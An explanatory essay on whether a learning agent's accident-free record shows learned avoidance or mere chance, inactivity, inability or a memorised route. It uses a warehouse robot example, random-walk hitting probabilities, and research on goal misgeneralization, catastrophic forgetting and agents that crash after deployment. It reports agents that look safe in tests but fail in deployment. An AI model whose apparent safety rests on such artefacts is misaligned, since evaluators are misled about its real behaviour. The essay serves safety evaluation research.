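# Whether safe behaviour in learning agents can arise by chance, and how to test for learned avoidance

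## What it means for an agent to have learned to avoid a danger

A learning agent is a program, robot or animal whose behaviour changes with experience. Researchers who train such agents and engineers who deploy them often want to know whether an agent has learned to avoid some danger. Their evidence is usually a record of how many attempts the agent has made and how many ended in accidents. But an agent can have a record with no accidents without having learned anything about the danger.

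Suppose a robot carries goods across a warehouse, from a loading bay to the shelves on the far side. There is a small patch of spilled oil on the floor, where the robot's wheels would lose their grip. The robot has made 1,000 trips without touching the oil. Perhaps it has learned to keep away from spills, or perhaps it would drive straight through any spill in its path, but its usual route passes ten metres from this one.

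### How the robot learns

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from numerical feedback. At each step the robot is in a state, which includes its position, its load and what its camera picks up. It takes an action, such as driving forward or turning left, which leads to a new state and yields a reward, a number that the robot is trained to maximise over time. A penalty is a negative reward. In cliffworld, a small teaching example in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), the agent loses 100 points for walking off the cliff. The warehouse robot might likewise earn points for a delivery and lose 100 for driving into oil. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prefer to keep a reward for the task separate from a cost for safety violations. Under either scheme, the robot usually has to reach the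 oil before it gets any feedback that oil is bad.

The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Learning changes the policy. The robot trains through repeated attempts at the task, called episodes, and each trip is one episode.

A robot that only repeated what had worked so far would miss better options, so training includes exploration, which means trying actions that do not currently look best. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes a simple and common method called epsilon-greedy choice, in which the agent takes the best-looking action in a share 1 − ε of its choices and explores in the remaining share ε. With ε at 0.1, a trip of 200 steps contains about 20 exploratory choices. These choices are typically random, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that such methods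 "make no attempt to avoid" dangerous situations. Early in training, nearly everything the robot does may be random exploration. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a factory arm that flails at random at first because it has not yet learned what to do.

In this vocabulary, the oil patch is the unsafe region, meaning the set of states the agent should not enter, or of actions it should not take in particular states. An entry is one occasion when the agent enters such a state or takes such an action. A clean record is a run of test episodes with no entries.

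### Rival explanations of a clean record

A robot can stay out of the oil by chance. If the patch is small and the floor is large, a robot that wanders about with no information on spills will often miss the oil for a long time. Chance avoidance is avoidance that would also be likely in an agent that does not respond to the danger.

The task itself may also keep an agent away from a danger. If the shortest way to the shelves runs along the north wall and the oil lies near the south wall, a robot trained only to deliver quickly will never meet the oil. Designers of safety tests have to guard against this. Ray and colleagues ran ordinary learning algorithms, with no safety constraint, in their own test environments to show that these were not "trivially" safe, meaning that learning to do the task well did not also make an agent safe.

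An inactive agent can also appear to have learned avoidance. If the warehouse log counts a trip whenever the robot receives an order, the 1,000 trips may include many on which it barely left the bay. In a standard memory test for animals, a mouse gets a shock on entering a dark compartment, and the experimenter later takes staying out as a sign that it remembers. A sluggish mouse also stays out, so *Protective Effects of Hydrolyzed Chicken Extract (Probeptigen®/Cmi-168) on Memory Retention* first measured how much each mouse moved around an open box for ten minutes. Penalties can themselves cause inactivity. Ray and colleagues warn that if the penalty is too severe, the agent may fail to learn anything, including the task.

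An agent may also stay safe because it is unable to reach the danger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, distinguish capability, which is what a system would usually succeed in doing if it tried, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. A robot whose wheels cannot climb a low kerb around the oil lacks the capability to enter, so its clean record is not evidence about its propensity.

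A test of phone-operating agents shows how far inability can distort a safety score. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored eight agents at 684 moments where the next tap could do harm. AutoGLM 9B took the unsafe action in 9.5% of cases, slightly less often than the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 10.4%. Gemini took the safe action in 62.0% of cases and AutoGLM in 19.0%, a difference that counting only harms would miss. In the other 71.5%, AutoGLM did nothing useful; for example, it tapped somewhere irrelevant or produced a malformed command.

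A memorised route or place is harder to spot because the agent is active and competent. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It had learned to go in the direction that had always led to the coin in training. That experiment concerns a goal, but the same could happen with a danger. For example, a robot that has learned to bear left after the third pillar will avoid the oil for as long as the oil stays to the right of that pillar.

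The remaining explanation, and the one the warehouse manager hopes for, is that the robot stays out of this spill because it has learned something about spills.

### Two conditions for learned avoidance

An agent has learned to avoid a danger only if its behaviour depends on that danger, so that changing the danger would change the behaviour. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use a similar idea in *Discovering Agents* to define agency in general. In their example, a rock that is just the right size blocks a pipe, but its success is accidental because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. To test whether a system is systematically directed at an outcome, they propose checking for counterfactual adaptation, meaning that the system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

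For the robot one can write the dependence as a difference between two probabilities:

d = P(robot crosses the patch when it is dry) − P(robot crosses the patch when it is oily)

A robot that would cross the patch on 30% of its trips when it is dry, and never crosses it when it is oily, has d = 0.3, the difference between the two rates. A robot that always follows the north wall never crosses the patch, whether dry or oily, so d = 0. Both robots have logged 1,000 trips without entering the oil. Counting entries only estimates how often a robot crosses the patch when it is oily. Finding d also requires knowing how often it would cross the patch when dry.

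Even d needs care, because an agent can learn without showing it. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, call this the problem of "behavioral silence", so they define learning as altering a system's behavioural potential, whether or not the change ever shows in its behaviour. The robot on the north wall might have learned about oil but never had occasion to use that knowledge. The comparison is informative only on an exposure, an occasion when the unsafe region is within the agent's reach, whether or not the agent enters it.

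The second condition is that the dependence came from learning. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter with a hard-coded routine that takes over whenever it flies too close to the ground. The helicopter meets the first condition, since its behaviour depends on where the ground is, but not the second, because a programmer put the dependence there. Lövdén and colleagues make a similar distinction for living things. They count a change as learning when it results from processing information from the environment, which excludes changes caused by injury or ageing.

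*On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* offers a very plain picture of the learned kind.

That 2016 paper describes an algorithm, A-learning, that flags any combination of observed feature and action that has led to an unpleasant signal. The agent then avoids flagged combinations. A robot running A-learning that had never touched oil would have no flags for oil, but its log would look the same as that of a robot that had slipped on oil once in training, gained a flag and avoided oil ever since. Testing the second condition requires a comparison robot, such as a task-only agent, which is trained on the same task in the same way but without any penalty or information about the danger.

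It is harder to say what sort of change to the danger should count. Engineers often freeze a policy once training ends, and Kenton and colleagues observe that a frozen policy will not adapt when its actions start to have different effects. If the oil becomes harmless but looks the same, a frozen robot will keep steering around it. The robot can still respond if the oil is moved, provided its sensors detect oil and its policy uses that information. Animals and people can behave similarly. Ball and Gunaydin (2022), in *Measuring maladaptive avoidance*, describe habitual avoidance, which is triggered by a cue and insensitive to outcomes, as when someone still checks the locks on leaving home long after doing so has stopped being useful. It seems reasonable to call both cases learned avoidance, since the behaviour still follows the signs of the danger. But it no longer depends on the harm itself,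 so anyone running a test should know whether they have changed the signs or the harm.

### Safe outcomes and safe dispositions

Ray and colleagues report a definition from the research literature in which people label states as safe or unsafe, and an agent counts as safe if it never enters an unsafe one. By that standard, the warehouse robot has been safe for 1,000 trips, whatever the reason. A safe outcome like this can arise by chance.

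A safe disposition concerns what the robot would do. Philosophers' usual example is a glass that is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. On the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a thing is disposed to behave in a certain way in certain conditions if and only if it would behave that way if those conditions arose. *Dispositions* also discusses cases where a thing's disposition does not match what it would do. Packing material can keep a fragile glass from breaking, and in the same way a fence can keep a careless robot out of the oil. A robot that reliably steers away from spills may also slide into one because a colleague bumped it. So neither a single slide into a spill nor a clean record proves whether the robot has the disposition.

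If a manager will run the same robot on the same route past the same spill for a modest number of trips, it may only matter whether the robot avoids accidents. Whether it has a disposition to avoid the spill matters once something changes, and which changes make it matter depends on why the robot had no accidents before.

| Why the record is clean | What can end it |
|---|---|
| Chance | More trips |
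| The task route passes elsewhere | A new delivery point beyond the oil |
| Inactivity | Anything that gets the robot moving |
| Inability | Better wheels, sensors or software |
| A memorised route or place | A spill somewhere else |
| Learned avoidance of spills | A spill the robot fails to recognise |

The kind of safety in the first row fails if the agent runs for long enough. If a wandering robot had a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting the oil on each trip, it would have about a 61% chance of avoiding the oil for 1,000 trips, but over 10,000 trips it would hit the oil five times on average. Inability is worrying for a different reason, which is that engineers are always trying to remove it. Tang and colleagues call this kind of harmlessness brittle because it may disappear as soon as the model gets better at reading the screen and carrying out actions. An agent that was safe in training may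 also be unsafe in deployment. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), some agents seldom visited unsafe states during training, did not learn about them, and crashed frequently once deployed.

### Passive and active avoidance

Psychologists divide avoidance into two kinds. Ball and Gunaydin define passive avoidance as withholding a response to prevent harm, and active avoidance as performing a learned action to prevent it. *Threat of shock promotes passive avoidance, but not active avoidance* gives the example of a shopper who dreads meeting people and could stay at home (passive) or walk down a different aisle (active). The classic laboratory version of active avoidance is the shuttle box, which has two chambers with floors that can deliver a shock. A tone warns the rat, which learns to cross to the other chamber before the shock comes.

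Random behaviour is far more likely to look like passive avoidance than active avoidance, because more of the possible actions avoid the harm. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018), in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, point out that in active avoidance a specific behaviour prevents the harm, while almost anything else (grooming, exploring, sitting still) lets it happen. In passive avoidance, the harm follows a specific act, such as pressing a lever, and almost anything else avoids it. Suppose an agent picks at random among ten actions. If one of the ten causes harm, the agent escapes nine times in ten and has a 59% chance of coming through five such moments unharmed. If only one of the ten prevents harm, its chance of coming through all five is 1 in 100,000.

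Passive avoidance is also ambiguous for a reason unrelated to chance. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues caution that when a rat stops pressing a lever that has started to deliver shocks, we can infer little about the cause from the drop in pressing. The rat may have learned that pressing brings the shock, or the lever and its surroundings may frighten it into freezing.

The avoidance in the warehouse record is mostly passive. The robot only has to keep from driving into one small patch of oil, so nearly everything else it could do counts as success. That would not be true if the oil were spreading towards a parked robot, which would have to drive away in time. It would also not be true if the oil lay across the only direct route to the shelves, because a robot that simply carried on with its deliveries would drive into it. To avoid the oil, the robot would have to take a particular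 detour at a particular point on every trip.

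## How often random movement enters a small unsafe region

How long a robot moving at random is likely to miss the oil depends on the size of the unsafe region. That size is hard to judge because every number in the robot's state, such as its speed, heading or battery charge, adds a dimension to the space in which it moves.

### Volume in many dimensions

Suppose n numbers describe the state, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The possible states then fill a cube with sides of length 1. Let the unsafe region be a ball, meaning all the states within a distance r of some central state. Its volume, which is also its share of the cube, is

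V = π^(n/2) × r^n / Γ(n/2 + 1)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions (for a whole number m, Γ(m + 1) = m!). A ball of radius 0.1 takes up about 3.1% of the space in 2 dimensions, 0.42% in 3, and only 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of it in 10. Most of this drop comes from r^n, since every extra dimension multiplies the volume by another 0.1. But even a ball wide enough to touch every face of the cube, with r = 0.5, shrinks from 79% of the space in 2 dimensions to 0.25% in 10.

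The chance rate, p0, is the probability per episode that an agent which has learned nothing about the danger enters the unsafe region. If such an agent landed on one random state per episode, p0 would equal the ball's volume. The agent would then have a 1.5% chance of avoiding the ball for 1,000 episodes in 3 dimensions, and would almost certainly avoid it for that long in 10 dimensions.

Real agents pass through many states in an episode, so the volume of an unsafe region is the wrong measure of how often they enter it. A robot can drive through the oil and end up on dry floor. *Spectral-Capacitary Bounds for Homological Recovery from Reflected Brownian Trajectories* (Guillaume, 2026) considers a particle moving at random in a closed region. In n dimensions, where n is at least three, the particle takes a time of order 1/r^(n−2) to hit a ball of radius r. An observer who only checked its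 position at intervals would estimate a time of order 1/r^n, because the particle can enter and leave the ball between checks. With r = 0.1, the estimate based on volume is too long by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants.

### The chance of ever hitting a ball

The standard model of random movement is Brownian motion, which is what a random walk becomes when its steps are very small and very frequent. It has no preferred direction and no memory. Suppose it starts at a distance R from the centre of a ball of radius r, in a space without walls. The probability that it ever hits the ball, however long it runs, is

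P = (r/R)^(n−2) in three or more dimensions

P = 1 in two dimensions

Leman and Maazoun (2020), in *Exercise sheet 6*, set both results as a problem for master's students. The table compares this probability with volume.

| Dimensions | Volume of a ball of radius 0.1 | Chance of ever hitting a ball when r/R = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.031 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.0042 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.00049 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.000053 | 0.001 |
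| 10 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ |

The formula can be derived by drawing a much larger sphere of radius L around the ball and working out the chance of reaching the ball before the outer sphere. Since the movement has no preferred direction, the chance from any point equals the average of the chances from the points on a small sphere around it, which makes it a harmonic function. Such a function, if it depends only on the distance R, has the form a + b/R^(n−2) in three or more dimensions and a + b log R in two. The chance is 1 at the surface of the ball and 0 at the outer sphere, which determines a and b. *Brownian Motion, "Diverse and Undulating"* (2007) then lets L go to infinity, which gives (r/R)^(n−2).

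In two dimensions, a random walker that starts at distance R from the centre of a disc of radius r has a chance of log(L/R)/log(L/r) of hitting the disc before it reaches distance L. This chance approaches 1 as L grows, but very slowly. For a walker that starts ten radii from the centre, it is 50% when L is ten times the starting distance, 75% when L is a thousand times that distance, and 90% when L is a billion times that distance.

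A robot that wandered at random over a warehouse floor would eventually find the oil, even if the floor were infinite, because the floor is two-dimensional. In three or more dimensions, Brownian motion in a space without walls eventually leaves any bounded region for good, so a walker that has missed the unsafe region for a long time may well never hit it.

### Capacity

For regions that are not balls, capacity replaces volume. In *Extremal geometry of a Brownian porous medium*, Goodman and den Hollander (2012) explain capacity as a measure of how likely Brownian motion is to hit a region from far away. In n dimensions, doubling a region's width in every direction multiplies its volume by 2^n and its capacity by 2^(n−2).

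Capacity also depends on shape. In *Heating Up Decision Boundaries*, Georgiev, Franken and Mukherjee (2021) use Brownian motion to study how easily random noise pushes an image classifier into error. They point out that, of all regions with the same volume, a ball is the hardest to hit, and flattening it into a large thin sheet makes it easier to hit. Surface area alone doesn't determine how easily a region is hit either. In their example, a fully open book is more likely to be hit by a randomly moving particle than the same book half closed, although its pages have the same area. So a robot moving at random is more likely to hit a thin film of oil spread across an aisle than the same amount of oil in a round puddle.

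The same idea applies to software agents, which move in steps. In *Martin Capacity for Markov Chains*, Benjamini, Pemantle and Peres study processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. An agent with a fixed policy is such a process if its state includes everything that affects what happens next. They calculate the capacity of a set of states from the expected number of visits that the process makes to each state. If the process eventually drifts away for good, its chance of ever visiting the set is between half the capacity and the full capacity.

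### What changes in a bounded space

Most agents move in a bounded space, where random movement that can reach every part will eventually enter any given ball of radius r. How long this takes depends on the number of dimensions, n. On Guillaume's scale, the time is of order log(1/r) in two dimensions and 1/r^(n−2) in three or more. For r = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is about 2 units of time in two dimensions, 10 in three and 100 million in ten.

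Goodman and den Hollander study the gaps that a Brownian path leaves in a space that wraps around at its edges. In n dimensions, where n is at least three, the typical gap after time t has a width of order t^(−1/(n−2)). Halving that width takes a run twice as long in three dimensions and 256 times as long in ten.

They also show that, in three or more dimensions, a large gap remains because the path happens to miss that spot, even though it spends the usual amount of time nearby. An agent that moves this way could pass near an unsafe region as often as it passes near anywhere else and still never enter it.

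### The number of variables that define the danger

So far the unsafe region has been a ball, which restricts every variable at once, but many real dangers involve only one or two variables. Suppose a robot's motor burns out when its temperature is above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. The unsafe region then takes up 5% of the space whether the robot's state contains 2 numbers or 200. Its share of the space depends on the number of variables that define the danger, which can be far smaller than the number that describe the agent.

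The number of dimensions also does not affect the chance that a random path crosses a flat boundary. Georgiev and colleagues calculate this chance for Brownian motion that starts at a distance a from the boundary and runs for a time t. Only movement towards or away from the boundary matters, and this movement is itself Brownian motion in one dimension. The chance is 2Φ(−a/√t), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. This is 32% when a = √t and 4.6% when a = 2√t.

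By the same reasoning, if k variables define the danger, the hitting formula applies with k in place of n. Two coordinates define the oil patch, so adding sensors to the robot does not make random movement less likely to enter the patch.

Random movement is less likely to reach an unsafe state when several conditions must hold at once. Suppose the robot skids only if it is on the oil and its load and rate of turn are both in the top 5% of their ranges. If the patch covers 3.1% of the floor, and position, load and rate of turn are independent and evenly spread, the dangerous states take up about 0.008% of the space. Independence is a strong assumption, though. If the heaviest loads always go down the aisle with the oil, the dangerous combination will be more common.

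More dimensions can make accidents more likely. Suppose a robot has 10 independent readings, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each must stay below 0.95. At least one reading will exceed its limit in 40% of random states. With 50 readings, the figure is 92%.

### Dynamics that lead towards or away from the danger

The formulas above also assume that movement is equally easy in every direction. If the warehouse floor slopes towards a drain and the oil has collected there, a robot that wanders at random will keep ending up in the oil, however small the patch.

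*When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (Liu and Brunskill, 2018) discusses a standard example called the chain. The states form a row, and the agent starts at the left end. In each state, one action moves it a step to the right and the other sends it back to the start. An agent that picks between the two actions at random spends half its time in the starting state, a quarter in the next, an eighth in the one after that, and so on. In a chain of 20 steps, it spends about a millionth of its time at the far end. It would almost never encounter a danger there, even though all 21 states are equally large and it could not miss a danger at the start.

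Liu and Brunskill measure how hard an environment is to explore by its covering length. This is the number of time steps an agent needs, from any starting state, to have at least a 50% chance of trying every action in every state. A random agent that runs for the covering length therefore has at least a 50% chance of entering every unsafe state and taking every unsafe action.

In the chain, the covering length grows exponentially with the chain's length. A random agent takes about 2 million steps on average to reach the end of a 20-step chain, and about 2 billion for a 30-step chain. An agent that always moved right would need only 20 or 30 steps. A random agent may therefore almost never enter a small unsafe region that a purposeful agent could reach quickly.

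Liu and Brunskill prove an upper limit on the covering length under random movement. The limit depends on how rarely the agent visits the least-visited states and how tight the worst bottleneck is. In most grid worlds, where an agent moves between neighbouring squares, every move can be reversed, so there is no square that the agent visits extremely rarely. Liu and Brunskill conclude that random exploration works well in these worlds. An open warehouse floor is much like a grid world.

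They contrast this with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross several rooms full of traps and returns to the starting point after dying. A player that moves at random quickly meets the traps near the start, but they always kill it before it reaches the traps in later rooms.

### How far random exploration gets in practice

Many successful learning algorithms rely on random exploration, even though exponential covering lengths suggest it should achieve very little in large environments. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) investigated why in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They used a program to list every state in 155 tasks from common benchmarks, including Atari games and small grid worlds. Some tasks had tens of millions of states. The lists let them calculate exactly how good each action would be if the agent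 behaved randomly from then on.

In about two-thirds of the tasks, an agent would play perfectly if it always chose the action that leads to the best results when every later action is random. For example, if a robot that drives at random reaches the shelves a little more often after one turning than after the other, comparing enough random trips will show which way to turn. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found a perfect policy in 80 of the 104 tasks with this property, but in only 15 of the 51 without it.

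The effective horizon generalises this property. It is roughly the number of steps an agent must plan ahead exhaustively if it uses random play to judge what comes after. Laidlaw and colleagues define it using a simple algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random continuations, and picks the first action of the best sequence. With A available actions, the effective horizon is k + log_A(m), for the best choice of k and m. The experience the algorithm needs grows exponentially with the effective horizon and depends much less on the full length of the task.

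The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway have an effective horizon of at most 10.2. In the worst case, a 50-step task with three actions could take about 10²⁵ steps to learn, but PPO learned this one in under 1.5 million. For PPO, estimates based on covering length were typically wrong by a factor of about 6 million, compared with 31 for those based on the effective horizon. Covering length gives overestimates because an agent can learn a task perfectly without visiting every state.

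Laidlaw and colleagues measured progress towards rewards, not entries into unsafe regions. But their results imply that an agent can finish training without visiting large parts of its environment, and so without encountering any dangers there. The results also suggest that a danger reachable by only one long sequence of actions would be as hard to find by chance as a reward in the same place. The study covered only environments without randomness, and its measure does not account for an agent's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar states.

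Once an agent has learned its task, its movement is no longer random. A random walker needs about 100 times as long to get ten times as far from its starting point, while a robot driving to the shelves needs only ten times as long. Whether the robot meets the oil depends mainly on its route. The formulas for random movement don't give the chance rate for such an agent, so testers have to measure it.

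### Many episodes and many dangers

If each episode carries the same independent probability p0 of an entry, the chance of at least one entry in N episodes is

1 − (1 − p0)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−p0 × N)

If random movement enters the unsafe region in an average of one in a million episodes, the chance of at least one entry is 1% over 10,000 episodes, 63% over a million, and 95% over 3 million. The chance is the same whether one robot runs a million episodes or 100 robots run 10,000 each.

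The formula fails if the episodes are not independent. A hundred robots with the same software on the same route might all miss the oil every time, or all hit it on the first day. The rate can also change, for instance when a busier season brings more spills.

Risk adds up across unsafe regions as well as over time. *Configurations of Balls in Euclidean Space that Brownian Motion Cannot Avoid* (Carroll and Ortega-Cerdà, 2007) covers Brownian motion among infinitely many balls. In n dimensions, where n is at least three, the probability of hitting a ball of radius r centred at distance R from the starting point is (r/R)^(n−2). If these probabilities have a finite sum, the motion has some chance of never hitting any of the balls. If the sum is infinite, and the balls are far enough apart and not too large for their distance, the motion is certain to hit at least one.

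In three dimensions, for example, we can place about m² balls of radius 1/m² at each whole-number distance m from the start, beginning a long way out. A random path would have a 1/m³ chance of hitting any one of these balls if it were alone in the space. The chances for the balls at distance m therefore add up to about 1/m, and the sum of 1/m over all distances is infinite. A random path cannot avoid all the balls, even though they are so small that someone at the starting point could see past them in nearly every direction. Balls packed close together add less to the chance of a hit, because a path that misses one will often miss its neighbours too.

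### Agents that have to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent cannot stay safe for ever in a dangerous environment if it is strongly asymptotically optimal. This means that in every computable environment (roughly, any world that a computer program could simulate), the agent's expected future reward converges to the best available from its current situation.

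This is less demanding than it sounds, because an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if no action would improve its situation. But the agent cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, including those that change over time or where it can make mistakes it can never undo. It also runs continuously, with no resets.

The theorem makes one assumption about the agent's true environment, which is that no course of action brings near-maximal rewards forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible once the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with more than some fixed probability.

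If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but an agent acting in the real world would have to lose much of its ordinary ability before it could no longer destroy itself.

The proof first shows that the agent will carry out every computable plan infinitely often, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent gave up on some plan after trying it ten times. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which an eleventh try brings maximal rewards forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it cannot give up.

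Some of those plans are dangerous. If one of them has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent on each try, the chance of surviving N tries is at most (1 − ε)^N, which falls to zero as N grows. Risk accumulates as it does in the warehouse, except that here the guarantee requires the agent to keep taking the risk.

One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out, but he never tried it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to.

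Cohen and colleagues also prove a slightly weaker result for agents that only become optimal on average over time. Neither theorem shows how soon the disaster comes, and most agents in use are not guaranteed to become optimal in either sense. Epsilon-greedy exploration, for example, can miss features of an environment that appear at longer and longer intervals. Engineers usually reset agents during training, so an agent that enters the unsafe region in a simulator can continue afterwards. The theorems therefore do not imply that any particular warehouse robot will drive into the oil.

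An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. A Bayes-optimal agent assigns a probability to each environment it might be in and acts to maximise its expected reward. Cohen and colleagues show that such an agent may stop exploring. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing at first and may start giving 1 at some unknown time, or never. Early on, trying the second action raises the agent's expected average reward from 0.5 to about 0.59, with later rewards counting for less.

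If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that this action will ever give a reward falls below 1%. Trying it again is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent sticks with the safe action, which is worth 0.5. If the second action became deadly at step 101, the agent would have a perfect safety record without ever having encountered the danger.

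## What an agent learns about dangers it rarely or never meets

An agent can learn from a penalty only after incurring it. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of entering the penalised area in each episode, and it trains for 100,000 episodes. About 90 of every 100 robots trained this way will never enter the area. Raising the penalty from 100 points to 100 million would not change the policy these robots learn. Each would end up identical to a task-only agent that began with the same settings and made the same random choices.

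Entries are so rare that the robot has little chance to learn from them, and their rarity also makes it look safe in tests. If its chance of an entry is still one in a million per trip after training, it has a 99.9% chance of completing 1,000 test trips without one.

### What the value of an unvisited state rests on

Many agents choose actions by estimating their value. The estimate Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent calculates a target after each step:

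y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions available there, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (y − Q(s, a))

The learning rate α sets how far it moves.

The simplest agents keep these estimates in a table, with a separate number for each action in each state. Each number changes only when the agent takes that action in that state. If every number starts at 0, the value of driving onto the oil stays at 0 until the robot does it. With α = 0.1, a penalty of 100 that ends the episode moves the value from 0 to −10. After the robot has driven onto the oil ten times, the value is about −65, still short of the full −100.

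A starting value of 0 can draw the robot to an untried patch or keep it away for reasons unrelated to oil. If the robot loses a point with every step, familiar parts of the floor have negative values, and the untried patch, still at 0, looks better than all of them. If the robot earns points along its usual route, the untried patch looks worse, so the robot keeps away from it, just as it would from a dry patch it had never tried.

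A table is impractical when there are many states, so most modern agents use a neural network, which calculates every value from one shared set of parameters. An update that corrects the value of one state also shifts the values of others. The value of a state the agent has never visited is therefore an extrapolation, which depends on the network's design, its random starting parameters and the states it has learned from, especially those that look similar. A robot that has skidded on water may correctly give a low value to a shiny patch of oil, but the extrapolation can also be wrong.

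Algorithms that adjust the policy directly, such as PPO, have the same problem, because they make an action more or less likely based on what happened after the agent tried it.

### Agents that seldom met the trap

An experiment in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* shows how badly extrapolation can fail. Agents moved around a square map with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. In training, they started in the lower left. A simulated user labelled the states they visited as good, unsafe or neutral, and a neural network learned to predict the labels. Some agents moved at random while collecting labels, and others went wherever the network predicted the highest reward. Both kinds rarely reached the trap.

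The researchers then started the agents in the upper right corner, so that they had to go round the trap to reach the goal. The agents got caught in the trap about 75% of the time and never completed the task. Their networks had not learned to recognise any unsafe states. In training, the goal had been up and to the right of the starting point, and the networks wrongly predicted that continuing that way, past the goal and towards the trap, would also be good.

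The researchers chose the two starting corners to create this problem, so the 75% is not an estimate of how often it happens elsewhere. But they found a similar weakness in a car-racing game where training and testing began in the same way. The comparison agents rarely left the road while collecting labels, and their networks could not reliably distinguish good driving from unsafe driving.

### Agents that met the danger and still failed

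More encounters do not always solve the problem. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on five-by-five grids, each with one lava square and one goal. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for stepping on the lava. The agents trained for a million episodes on a limited set of layouts, then faced layouts they had never seen.

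A standard deep Q-network (DQN), which combines Q-learning with a neural network, still walked into the lava on some new layouts after training on 1,000. It did not generalise what it had learned to every new layout, and a lack of penalties cannot explain this because it had met lava in training. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents generalised perfectly in similar grids, but only after training on 10,000 layouts.

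Two changes reduced the accidents. The first was averaging the values from nine separately trained networks. In one example, a network acting alone would have stepped into the lava, but a safe move scored higher on the average of the nine. The second was training a separate classifier to recognise and block catastrophic actions. The classifier sometimes seemed overcautious, and with more than 100 training layouts, the agent that used it reached the goal less often than the plain DQN.

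Combining agents helped much less in a simplified version of CoinRun, where the danger was falling into lava. In the grid, the harm comes one step after the mistake, but in CoinRun the agent jumps and can no longer avoid the lava once it is in mid-air. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the longer delay between mistake and harm made the danger harder to learn.

### Learning, forgetting and returning

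An agent can also learn to avoid a danger and then lose what it learned because it no longer meets the danger. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) designed a small game, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate this. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The player's position is a number between 0 and 1, and each move shifts it by 0.01 to the left or right, with some random noise. The reward on each turn equals the position, so higher positions give more reward. If the player goes past either edge, it falls off and the episode ends.

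The best policy is to climb until the edge is close and then step back. A DQN soon learns a good policy and stops falling, but with further training it switches to moving right wherever it is and starts falling again.

A DQN can forget a danger because it usually learns from a replay buffer, a store of recent steps from which it draws examples at random. Once the agent stops falling, new safe steps gradually replace the old falls in the buffer. The remaining examples all show that higher is better, and the network can extend that pattern up to the edge. If a warehouse trip takes 200 steps and the buffer holds 10,000, the robot's only contact with oil disappears from the buffer after 50 clean trips.

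A larger penalty for falling does not help once the replay buffer contains no falls. Storing every experience does not fully solve the problem either, because falls make up an ever smaller share of the examples. An agent that stores a separate value for each state in a table would not forget in this way, since updates to other states would leave the value for the edge unchanged.

Adventure Seeker is an artificial case, but Lipton and colleagues found something similar in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The DQN never stopped making catastrophic mistakes, and eventually made them at a constant rate.

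Their remedy was a second network, which they call a fear model, that estimates the probability F that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps. Half of its training examples always come from a store of steps that preceded catastrophes, which the agent never empties. The agent subtracts λ × F(s′) from the target y, where λ sets the strength of this penalty.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Showing the ordinary DQN its past catastrophes more often did not have this effect. The fear model was less successful in the Atari game Seaquest, where the agents scored more points but lost lives about as often as before.

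A tester who examined the Adventure Seeker agent during its good phase would have found real learned avoidance, but the agent lost it as training continued. Freezing the policy prevents this kind of forgetting. An agent that keeps learning after deployment can still forget, particularly if it goes a long time without an accident.

### Exploits that language models have not found

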